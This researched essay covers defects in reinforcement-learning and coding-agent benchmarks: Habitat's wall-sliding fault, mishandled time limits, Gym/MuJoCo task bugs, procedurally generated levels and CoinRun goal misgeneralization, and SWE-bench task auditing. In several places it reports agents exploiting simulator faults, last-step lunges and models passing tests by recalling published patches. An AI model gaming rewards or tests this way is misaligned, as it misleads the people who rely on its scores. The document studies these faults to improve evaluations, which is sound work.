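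Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination was the competition's own settings with sliding turned off, which raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.844 for success and from 0.603 to 0.875 for SPL. The simulator had ranked nine of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order by SPL, and with sliding off it misranked five. The team chose the settings using the same nine agents and the same room, so the new figures probably overstate the improvement slightly. But only one setting changed, and there was a good physical reason to change it.

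Whether sliding produced worse robots is less clear. Kadian and colleagues write that policies exploiting it "fail disastrously in the real world", but their measurements are mixed. The table gives SPL for six of the nine agents. "Gibson" is a collection of scanned buildings, and "noise" is random error in the robot's movements during training.

| Sensor | Training | Real robot | Gibson, sliding on | Gibson, sliding off |
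|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth camera | sliding, no noise | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Depth camera | no sliding, full noise | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Depth estimated from colour | sliding, no noise | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Depth estimated from colour | no sliding, full noise | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Colour camera | sliding, no noise | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Colour camera | no sliding, full noise | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

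The agents trained with sliding did come to rely on it, losing 42–47% of their score when the team turned it off in the Gibson buildings. The other six agents lost 13–38%. On the real robot, however, the colour-camera agent trained with sliding beat its counterpart by a wide margin. The three agents not in the table trained without sliding and with half the noise, and each did worse on the robot than the sliding-trained agent with the same sensor. Every agent that trained with sliding also trained without noise, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The room was also simple, and the team warns against using it to judge how well the agents navigate, but the experiment does show that sliding made Habitat a poor test.

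*What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that Habitat still has sliding on by default, even after the fault was discovered, though most researchers now turn it off. Its authors checked several published code repositories and found that one method, FGPrompt, never changed the default. They ran the code and confirmed that sliding was on during both training and testing.

### When an episode only runs out of time

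Some simulator faults are easy to see, as when a robot slides through a corner, but others produce no strange behaviour and only make the agent somewhat worse.

PPO's second model, like similar networks in many other algorithms, estimates the value of each state, which is the total reward still to come, with later rewards counting a little less. The network learns by moving its estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. If the robot has fallen and the episode is over, no more reward will come, so the target is just the last reward.

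An episode can reach a real ending, or a time limit can cut it off. Researchers impose the limit, often 1,000 steps, to give the agent frequent fresh starts. They usually call a real ending termination and a cut-off truncation. Gym's `step` command marked both with the same flag, `done`.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the right target depends on what the limit is for. Suppose the robot should learn to walk indefinitely and the limit is only a convenience. With $r$ for the reward, $\gamma$ for the discount, $s'$ for the next state and $\hat{v}$ for the estimated value, the target is

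$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a real ending} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including when time runs out} \end{cases}$$

Now suppose the limit is part of the task, as in a contest to get as far as possible in $T$ steps. Reward then really does stop at the limit, but the agent must be able to observe how much time is left:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at any ending} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s',\,T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

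Here $t$ is the current step. Confusing a time limit with a fall can cause a large error. If a robot earns 1 point per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, walking forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.99), or 100 points. The correct target for a robot that is walking well is 1 + 0.99 × 100, which is also 100. If the program treats the time limit as a fall, the target at the last step is 1. The network is then given targets of both 100 and 1 for a robot that is walking equally well, and it settles on a value in between.

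The error gets worse as the agent improves, because only a good agent regularly reaches the time limit. On some robot tasks, Pardo and colleagues saw ordinary PPO keep up at first and then level off. With the first formula, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours. An agent that could observe the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the episode ended, which gained distance but was useless for learning to walk.

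The confusion had also distorted at least one published finding. Shangtong Zhang and Richard Sutton reported in 2017 that an agent can learn much less well when it keeps a large store of past experience to learn from. Pardo and colleagues repeated one of the pair's experiments, set in a small grid world, and got the same result. When they corrected the handling of the time limit, the size of the store made almost no difference.

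Other teams confirmed that the effect is real but often moderate. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measured a roughly 10–20% gain in total reward from the correction for legged robots, though training could succeed without it. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found clear improvements on two standard tasks and noted that researchers often overlook the issue or don't document how they handle it. That makes it hard to tell which published comparisons it affected. In 2022 Gym's maintainers wrote in the *v0.25.0 Release notes* that most implementations of deep reinforcement learning algorithms were incorrect because of this issue.

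### Errors in the standard robot tasks

Gym's robot tasks run on the MuJoCo physics engine, and hundreds of papers, perhaps thousands, have used them to compare algorithms. In October 2024 the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor Gymnasium, released a fifth version of the tasks and listed its corrections in *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*. The foundation doesn't say when each error began, but the tasks date from 2016 and kept the same robot models, so most of the errors lasted at most about eight years. The table also includes a correction to Taxi, a simple grid game, from the *Gymnasium Release Notes*.

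| Task | Fault | Corrected | How long it can have lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, a two-legged robot | Friction of 1.9 under the left foot and 0.9 under the right | October 2024 | Up to 8 years |
| Walking robots | A reward for being "healthy" (roughly, upright) even when the robot was not | October 2024 | Up to 8 years |
| Humanoid | The penalty for contact forces was always zero | October 2024 | About 6 years, if it began with MuJoCo 2.0 |
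| Pusher, an arm that pushes a block | The block was lighter than air | October 2024 | Unnoticed until MuJoCo 3 |
| Taxi | The optional rain did not behave as documented | April 2026 | 10 months |

Several of the diagnostic values that researchers use to check a run were also wrong. The field for the penalty for moving the joints sometimes held the penalty for contact instead, and the reported position was one simulation step behind.

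The contact penalty in the Ant and Humanoid tasks changed without anyone editing the tasks. According to *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, a bug report on GitHub, the contact forces became zero when users ran these tasks with MuJoCo 2.0. Two laboratories could therefore report results on Ant-v2 after training on different rewards, because they had installed different versions of MuJoCo. Gym's version numbers were supposed to prevent this, but they tracked changes to Gym's own code and not to MuJoCo.

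The first repair introduced a new inconsistency because version 4 of Ant left out contact forces by default. In a December 2022 discussion reproduced by Lightrun, one maintainer conceded that the team had overlooked how removing the contact-force penalty would change the total reward. Another suggested explaining the difference in the documentation to avoid creating a version 5.

Bug fixes in the MuJoCo 3 simulator exposed an old mistake in the Pusher task. Users had not noticed the block's strange behavior until then. The Farama Foundation disabled the old version of Pusher for anyone running MuJoCo 3.

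Other tasks needed corrections too. Lunar Lander's reset sometimes left part of the old world in place. CarRacing reported a completed track as truncation, so a program that handled truncation correctly would predict more reward beyond the finish line. In one mode of AntMaze, where a four-legged robot walks to a goal, the reward was always zero, even when the robot reached the goal, until the foundation corrected the fault in September 2023.

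These errors don't necessarily overturn the rankings in published papers. Researchers usually run all the algorithms in a comparison on the same version of a task, so each one is tested with the same uneven feet. Comparisons between papers are less reliable, especially where the simulator version changed the reward.

### Maintenance as a cost

OpenAI put few resources into Gym after releasing it in 2016, and by late 2020 nobody was maintaining it, according to the Farama Foundation's founding announcement (2022). In early 2021 OpenAI handed control to outside volunteers, who found that even installing Gym often no longer worked. By then it was the most widely used library in the field. By October 2022, when the volunteers launched the foundation, users had installed Gym more than 43 million times and over 32,000 GitHub projects relied on it.

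The volunteers continued the work under a new name, Gymnasium, and asked for donations so that the main developers could work on it full time. They argued that poor tools are the main barrier to wide use of reinforcement learning, because algorithms could already control fusion reactors and fly fighter jets, but only with teams of more than 15 specialists. This argument, made in a fundraising appeal, resembles the bottleneck claim. Research on Gym's tasks continued while Gym was neglected, so the neglect is better evidence that people undervalued maintaining environments than that poor maintenance limited what agents could learn.

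Some repairs broke existing programs. From Gym version 0.26, `step` returned five values instead of four, with separate flags for termination and truncation, and `reset` returned two values instead of one. Programs written for the old interface stopped with an error or received data in an unexpected form. The extra value from `reset` also caused Gym's own code to overwrite information about an episode's last step when several environments ran side by side, and the maintainers had to issue another fix.

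Gymnasium 1.0, released in October 2024, changed how parallel environments restart. Previously, handling truncation correctly took an extra calculation, and many programs left it out and treated every episode ending as a termination. The new method removed that difficulty but required users to change their training code again. Some asked for the old behaviour back, and version 1.1 restored it as an option four months later.

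Gymnasium is still in active development in 2026. Version 1.3.0, released on 22 April, corrected the Taxi environment, added support for a newer version of Python and listed ten more environments by outside developers, including the first in a new cybersecurity category. The oldest MuJoCo tasks moved to a separate package in 2025 because they depend on software that nobody maintains. Gym's old documentation site now contains only a notice to switch to Gymnasium. MuJoCo is also still changing, and its 2026 changelog includes a new way to calculate contact and elastic forces together. Somebody has to recheck the tasks whenever the engine changes, since the fault in the Pusher block was discovered after such a change.

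## Levels generated by programs, 2018–2022

Sticky actions stop an agent from relying on a memorised sequence of joystick moves, but the agent still plays the same levels throughout training. It can learn what to do at each spot on a familiar map, which works despite random delays but is useless on a new map. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, much as in an Atari game. An agent always started at the first level and moved on when it completed one. In most of the 16 games, agents became competent at the first several levels, but tests on randomly chosen levels showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

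Procedural generation uses a program to create levels instead of relying on a fixed set. The program takes a number, called a seed, and derives every choice from it, such as where the platforms go and which enemies appear. The same seed always gives the same level, so researchers can train on some seeds and keep others for testing. Writing the program takes work, but each new level after that takes almost none.

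### CoinRun and Procgen

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game built at OpenAI. The character starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles that kill on contact, and earns the game's only reward by collecting a coin at the far right. The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, which came to about two million levels. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. The team repeated the experiment five times and tested two neural networks, a small one familiar from Atari research and a deeper one. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

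| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, the small network and the deeper one were both nearly perfect on those levels but failed a third of new ones. The deeper network had almost closed this gap at 4,000 levels, while the small one still had a slight gap at 16,000. The number of levels needed also depends on the game. In randomly generated mazes, agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones, and the gap disappeared only at about 128,000 levels.

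More levels could also raise the score on the training levels. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. Cobbe and colleagues think the easier levels act as a curriculum, in which the agent learns skills it can use on the harder ones.

CoinRun became the first game in Procgen, the suite of 16 games from the 2019 paper. Agents in these games needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. Cobbe and colleagues wrote the games to run at thousands of steps per second on a single processor core, including drawing the images. Training for the usual 200 million steps took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, plus 60 hours of ordinary processor time.

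### Obstacle Tower, NetHack and XLand

Other teams wanted richer worlds than Procgen's small 2D games. *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) uses the Unity game engine to generate a 3D tower of up to 100 floors. For each floor, the generator first produces a plan of what the player must do, such as find a key, solve a puzzle and unlock the door to the stairs. It makes this plan by starting with an entrance connected to an exit and applying rules that add rooms and locks between them. It then lays the plan out on a grid, fills each room from a template, and chooses the lighting and one of five visual styles.

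An agent trained on a single tower climbed 7 floors in that tower but only 1 in new towers. An agent trained on 100 towers climbed 3.4 floors in new ones. When the new towers also had an unfamiliar visual style, it climbed 0.8 floors. Human players averaged about 15 floors in new towers after five minutes of practice.

The richer graphics made Obstacle Tower slow. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) reports laptop speeds of about 60 steps per second for Obstacle Tower, 13,130 for CoinRun and 14,400 for its own NetHack environment. At those speeds, 200 million steps on a single copy would take about four hours in CoinRun and 39 days in Obstacle Tower.

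Küttler and colleagues got both speed and complexity by reusing NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its world with text characters. It has more than 50 generated levels and hundreds of kinds of monsters and items. An earlier NetHack environment by other researchers had removed traps, boulders and locked doors, which tied it to one version of the game. Küttler and colleagues left the rules unchanged and added code to control the seeds and to pass the game's internal state to the agent.

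An unmodified game also benefits from the fixes its developers made for players. In NetHack, these fixes removed two exploits that a learning agent might have found. One hand-written program had grown strong by "pudding farming", which means creating and killing large numbers of black puddings for experience and items. Another had manipulated the game's random number generator.

But reusing an existing game brought back the problem of using its score as the reward. Expert players can win NetHack while deliberately keeping their score low, so Küttler and colleagues doubted that rewarding the score would be enough to teach an agent to win. The full game also makes it hard to study one skill at a time, so *MiniHack the Planet* (2021) offers tools for building small custom tasks from NetHack's monsters, objects and rules.

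DeepMind designed XLand from the start as a huge space of tasks. As Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, describe it, a task combines a 3D world, a goal for each player and the behaviour of the other players. Goals consist of simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow one. A goal can have several options, each with one or more conditions. If $\phi_{ij}$ is 1 when condition $j$ of option $i$ holds and 0 when it doesn't, the reward at each moment is

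$$r = \max_i \min_j \phi_{ij}$$

The minimum over an option's conditions is 1 only if all of them hold, and the maximum over the options is 1 if at least one option is complete. Choosing from about 200 basic conditions to fill three options of three conditions each gives more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

The agent receives the goal as input, and the software calculates the reward from that same goal. This rules out the fault in the Moto task, where the instruction and the grader did not match. The code that decides whether two objects are "near" each other could still be wrong, but the team only has to check it once. The trained agent earned at least some reward in every test task that a human could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek it had never played.

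None of these papers gives a development cost. The Procgen paper has four authors, the NetHack paper seven and the XLand paper 17, but the number of authors is at best a rough guide to cost.

### The coin at the right-hand end

Correcting one rule in a generator corrects every level, whereas a designer who draws thousands of levels by hand has to find and fix the mistakes in each one. But a biased rule also affects every level, including the test levels, since they come from the same generator. CoinRun's test levels can therefore show that an agent has memorised layouts, but not that it relies on a feature all the levels share.

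The coin is always at the far right of these levels. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of them for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Running right had always led to the coin in training, and it was apparently easier to learn than looking for the coin.

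To test whether the agent had learned to reach the wall at the end or simply to run right, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. PPO's second network, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The network that chooses actions had therefore learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, while the second network had learned to associate reward with the wall.

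An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it by accident, because the coin often lies in its path. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The standard agent was good at running right, but someone who saw only the 59% might think it was a mediocre coin collector.

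The researchers greatly improved the result by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, found that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level. But a little variation isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in mazes where the goal, a piece of cheese, was always in the top right corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

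The reward was correct in every level, so this isn't reward hacking. The CoinRun agent scores badly once the coin moves, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which scored well by doing the wrong thing. The coin's position wasn't a mistake in the original game, which OpenAI built to measure memorisation, but it becomes a defect when the levels are used to train an agent to look for coins. The 100,000 levels varied in their layouts, enemies and backgrounds, but not in the coin's position, which would have separated the two goals.

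### Levels that nobody can finish

A generator can also produce impossible levels, such as one with a gap too wide to jump. Cobbe and colleagues believed that more than 99% of the levels in each Procgen game were solvable, but did not guarantee it. They relied mostly on the rules for building levels to prevent impossible ones. In two of the platform games, the generator adds only platforms that the player can reach from the previous one. In another game, it never puts two spike obstacles next to each other, because together they might block the way. It also roughens long vertical walls to give the player ledges to climb.

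XLand restricts which pieces of terrain may be neighbours, so that ramps connect properly and the playable areas join up. Stooke and colleagues also describe a world as a graph. Each tile is a point, with an arrow to any neighbouring tile that a player can get to by walking, climbing a ramp or dropping down. A program can follow the arrows to find which places a player can reach.

A task can be useless even if its goal is reachable. For example, the goal "hold the sphere or don't hold the sphere" is always true, so every policy gets full reward. The XLand team removed such goals from its evaluation tasks, along with contradictory goals, which give every policy zero reward.

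### Choosing levels by regret

Even if every level is solvable, most may be too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) studied how a program might choose better levels. Scattering walls at random rarely produces anything like a maze. Training a second program to make the agent fail tends to produce unsolvable levels, because the surest way to make the agent fail is to wall off the goal.

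Their method, PAIRED, trains three programs together. One designs levels, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, both play them. The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train. The designer's reward is the regret, the amount by which the antagonist outscores the protagonist. If $U^\theta$ is the total reward an agent earns in a level with settings $\theta$, then

$$\text{regret} = U^\theta(\text{antagonist}) - U^\theta(\text{protagonist})$$

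The antagonist's reward is also the regret, while the protagonist learns to reduce it. The made-up scores below, from a game that rewards quick solutions, show the designer's reward for each kind of level.

| Level | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy for both agents | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Long maze that only the antagonist solves | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
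| Short maze that only the antagonist solves | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

A designer rewarded for making the protagonist fail could keep building the level with the walled-off goal. If the designer is rewarded for regret instead, that level earns it nothing, because the antagonist can't solve it either. Its best choice is then the short maze, the easiest level that the protagonist can't yet solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the designer has to find harder ones.

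Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes drawn by a person, giving each method 50 attempts per maze. On the two hardest mazes, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of attempts. Agents trained against a designer that was trained only to make them fail succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained on random levels never succeeded. The methods differed much less on the easier test levels.

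The antagonist is only a stand-in for the best possible player. If a level is solvable but neither agent can solve it yet, its regret is zero, just as if it were impossible. Regret also doesn't protect against a faulty grader. If the antagonist found an exploit that the protagonist had missed, the designer would get more reward for producing levels where the exploit works. The designer can vary only what the developers let it vary. In CoinRun, it could have moved the coin only if the developers had made the coin's position adjustable.

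### What language-model agents took over

The level counts from this period come from small networks that learned each game from scratch, so we can't use them to estimate how many tasks a large language model needs. NetHack is still useful, and *BALROG* (2024) includes it in a set of games for testing language-model agents. Language models now write many of the training tasks.

Engineers routinely check that software tasks are solvable by confirming that the gold patch passes the tests. This shows that at least one solution exists, but not that an agent could work it out from the issue.

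Choosing tasks by difficulty is also common, usually in a simpler form than PAIRED. Du and colleagues picked tasks of suitable difficulty before training, without a second agent to design them. GRPO gives impossible tasks no weight, as regret does, but it doesn't search for better ones.

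## Websites, desktops and code repositories as sandboxes, 2017–2026

An agent that does office work or programming has to practise on software similar to what it will use, such as online shops, spreadsheets and code repositories. Before language models could write these practice environments, researchers mostly copied existing software.

MiniWoB (2017) is an early collection of toy web pages. Each page has one instruction, such as to click a certain button or choose a date, and a script in the page checks whether the agent followed it. WebArena (2023) instead uses working copies of whole websites, including a shop and a forum, which researchers run on their own servers. OSWorld (2024) gives the agent a virtual machine with a full desktop and ordinary applications.

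Agents are harder to grade in larger environments such as desktops, where they can reach a goal in many ways and change many other things along the way. WebArena and OSWorld grade the state the agent leaves behind and ignore its own claim of success, according to Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*. Dong and colleagues (2026) still found that 15.3% of 150 failing verdicts sampled from WebArena, OSWorld and three similar benchmarks were wrong, according to Abrich (2026) in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*. They didn't check passing verdicts, so the figure excludes false positives.

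Some environments grade a program by what it does rather than how it is written. *Tmax* (2026) generates command-line tasks and has several kinds of grader. The simplest checks for an exact piece of text. Another runs the agent's program and a reference program on the same random inputs and checks that their outputs are identical, so the agent can write the program its own way.

A large part of the appeal of code repositories is that they come with tests that can be used to grade agents. But programmers wrote those tests for their own use, not for grading agents.

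### From a merged change to a task

A pull request is a proposed code change, which a project's maintainers review and may merge into the code. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python repositories and ended with the 2,294 tasks of SWE-bench. Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, started with 29.5 million and ended with 32,079 tasks in 20 programming languages. Their pipeline is more automated, but it follows the same basic method:

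1. A program selects merged pull requests that name the issue they resolve and that add or change tests. It splits each one by file name. The test files become the test patch, and everything else becomes the gold patch.
2. The program takes a snapshot of the repository from just before the change, when the bug was still there.
3. A language-model agent installs the project's dependencies, which are the other pieces of software it needs. The agent tries an installation, reads the errors and tries again, for about 25 turns on average. Builders of early benchmarks often did this by hand.
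4. A Docker image stores the result, so that the tests can run later without downloading anything.
5. The program adds the test patch and runs the tests, then adds the gold patch and runs them again. A task needs at least one fail-to-pass test to survive. Tests that pass both times are the pass-to-pass tests, which catch damage to other features.
6. Three language models read the issue, which will be the agent's instruction. If any of them finds it too vague, the program removes the task.
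7. The program repeats the test runs three times and removes tasks whose results vary.

Most candidates fail at installation or at the fail-to-pass check. Badertdinov and colleagues began installation with 583,809 candidates from 21,692 repositories and had 41,349 from 4,006 repositories left after the fail-to-pass check. The issue filter removed another 8,300, and the repeated runs removed 970. Installation typically fails because of a wrong tool version, a missing system library or the need for a private password. The pipeline works out the installation only once per repository, from the newest task, although older snapshots may need different versions.

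Builders also have to decide which tests to run. SWE-bench runs only the test files the pull request changed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) calls this weak, because a patch can break a feature those files don't cover. Badertdinov and colleagues run the project's whole test suite when they build a task. But running more tests creates more chances for an unrelated failure. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Dan, Da and colleagues had to narrow the test runs for 253 Go-language tasks because testing whole repositories had caused timeouts and exhausted memory.

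### What the check can't detect

Step 5 includes the standard quality check, which confirms that the gold patch passes and the original code fails. Let $C$ be the set of patches that correctly resolve the issue as written, and let $A$ be the set of patches that the tests accept. A sound task has $A = C$. If $g$ is the gold patch and $\varnothing$ is the empty patch, which changes nothing, the check establishes only that

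$$g \in A \quad\text{and}\quad \varnothing \notin A$$

The check tests two patches out of an unlimited number, so a task can pass it and still have many false negatives (correct patches outside $A$) and false positives (wrong patches inside $A$).

The check also assumes that $g$ is in $C$. In *Arctic-SWE*, an auditing model rejected 926 of 17,861 tasks because it judged that the gold patch did not fix the issue.

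False negatives and false positives are common partly because a programmer usually writes the tests after the fix is written, to make sure that later changes don't undo it. Such tests can depend on a function name that the programmer happened to choose, or leave most of the change untested. In one task that Dan and colleagues reviewed, the change added a cache, which stores results for reuse, but the tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed.

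The check is much better at catching broken evaluation software. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, wanted to score a coding agent after every round of revision. The official SWE-bench software scores only at the end, so they wrote their own scorer and tested it on the gold patches for 50 tasks. It failed 23 of them because of five faults in their own code. Without this check, they would have blamed the model for these failures. They fixed the two faults that affected several tasks and replaced part of the task pool, which they say probably made the pool easier than the original benchmark.

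Whether a task passes the check therefore depends on both the task and the software that runs it, so a task that once passed can later fail. *Arctic-SWE* reran the check on 21,099 tasks from three published collections, and 15.3% failed it or would not run.

### What the tasks cost to build

Training by imitation does not require tests. Jimenez and colleagues collected 19,000 more pull requests this way from 37 other repositories, but a reward cannot be calculated without tests. SWE-Gym, the source of the Moto task, supplied Python tasks with working tests. Because suitable pull requests are scarce, SWE-smith introduced bugs into working Python code until some of its tests failed. This method can produce many tasks from one installed repository, though tasks made from planted bugs may be less vague and messy than real bug reports. R2E-Gym is another collection of Python tasks, and *Arctic-SWE*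 reports training a model on 3,606 of them.

Badertdinov and colleagues give the most detailed costs. At typical commercial prices, the installing agent cost about 9 cents per repository, or $1,900 in all, which is about 6 cents for each of the 32,079 tasks they kept. Building and testing the candidates took 26,400 hours of machine time, about 50 minutes per finished task, and the finished images take up 26 terabytes. These figures don't include salaries or the cost of running the models that judged the issues.

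Checking tasks by hand is much more expensive. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) cites an estimate of about $100 and just over an hour of a person's time per task. At that price, checking all of SWE-rebench V2 would cost $3.2 million.

Badertdinov and colleagues write that a shortage of runnable environments holds back the training of coding agents. Their results suggest that money could ease the shortage. They gave the agent one attempt at installing each repository. In a trial on 103 tasks with known installation instructions, the best configuration succeeded 27% of the time with one attempt and 63% with ten. Ten attempts at every repository would have cost about $19,000 in model calls, plus more machine time to test the results. The trial used tasks from established benchmarks, so the gain on obscure repositories could be smaller. A lab with a large budget could still get many more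 tasks this way, but carefully checked tasks would be far more expensive.

The team also made over 120,000 tasks from pull requests with no linked issue, using a model to write the missing instruction from the pull request's description and code change. To see how often such instructions give away the answer, they generated 509 for pull requests that already had human-written ones. A language model classified 23% of the generated instructions as containing implementation details absent from the human-written version, and 2.4% as giving away the solution outright.

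### Labels that warn of a bad task

The issue filter in SWE-rebench V2 misses many vague issues. Badertdinov and colleagues compared several prompts for the filter with human ratings of SWE-bench issues. With the prompt they chose, 83% of the model's flags matched the human ratings, but the model flagged only about 10% of the issues that people had rated underspecified. Using three models and acting on a flag from any one of them should catch more.

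They therefore kept many doubtful tasks and labelled them. They ran seven models three times on each of 300 tasks and read the attempts to find out what goes wrong. This led to three main warning labels. The first marks tasks where a fix for the issue tends to fail tests of seemingly unrelated code, which isn't always a defect, because a fix that breaks something else ought to fail. The second marks tests that require a name the issue never gives, and the third marks issues that rely on an outside web page. A language model then labelled the whole collection.

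Models did much worse on tasks with warning labels. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of a sample of clean tasks within three attempts, but only 4% of a sample with warnings. The two samples had similar mixes of languages and sizes of code change. However, tasks that are hard but not broken would also have low pass rates, so this result can't show how many of the flagged tasks are broken. The team didn't compare models trained with and without the flagged tasks.

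### Screening SWE-bench by hand

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three developers assigned to each. They rated, from 0 to 3, how underspecified the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject a valid solution. OpenAI removed a task if any one of its three reviewers gave a rating of 2 or more or reported another serious problem.

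The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, 68.3% of the tasks failed the screening. OpenAI used 500 of the remaining tasks to create a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI says this procedure probably removed too many tasks. If each of three reviewers wrongly objected to 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, at least one would object to about 27% of sound tasks (1 − 0.9³). The 68.3% is the share of tasks that at least one reviewer seriously doubted, so the share that were faulty could be a good deal lower.

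But the screening did remove real obstacles. The best agent software using GPT-4o solved 16% of SWE-bench tasks and 33.2% of the Verified tasks. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the improvement did not come just from OpenAI removing hard tasks.

Epoch AI later put the share of flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified at 5–10%, partly because three people had reviewed each task. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of 138 tasks. OpenAI had selected these tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a second team confirmed any problem they found.

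In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests accepted only one implementation. One task was to make a diagramming tool read Python's type hints, but the tests loaded a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned. Any solution that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't mention. For example, one pull request in SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs. The task described only the last one, but its tests covered all three.

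The 59.4% applies to tasks that a strong model often failed, where false negatives are likely to be concentrated. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of all 500. So by OpenAI's definition, Epoch AI's estimate was too low even if the other 362 tasks had no defects. Some of them may, because the audit left out the tasks that models pass, and tests that accept wrong patches are more likely among those.

OpenAI also found that a model can use its memory to make up for a missing instruction. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue never clearly asked for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the issue for some tasks. If a lab trained a model on such tasks, the tests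 would reward it for remembering published code, as in the pandas task described earlier.

### SWE-Bench Pro and a withdrawn recommendation

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. Its builders had added written requirements and a list of function names to each issue, which should have prevented failures like the one over `get_annotation`. Within eight months, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

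In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had marked 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, then a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers checked each of the 286 tasks, and 249 were classed as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share could be higher.

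The two reviews differed most on tests that were too lenient. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. A lenient test is easier to overlook because it produces no failure to investigate.

Three months later Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, released a repaired version. They had changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). The table shows the main reason for each.

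| Main reason | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| The grading setup or container could decide the score regardless of the solution | 228 | 19 |
| The tests required something the instruction never stated | 119 | 22 |
| The tests left part of the change unchecked | 1 | 33 |
| The instruction gave away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicted the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

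The 66% includes tasks that were neither impossible nor trivial. In 223 tasks, the team changed only grading files, for example to run fewer irrelevant tests. The repairs under "Other" did not fix any defects.

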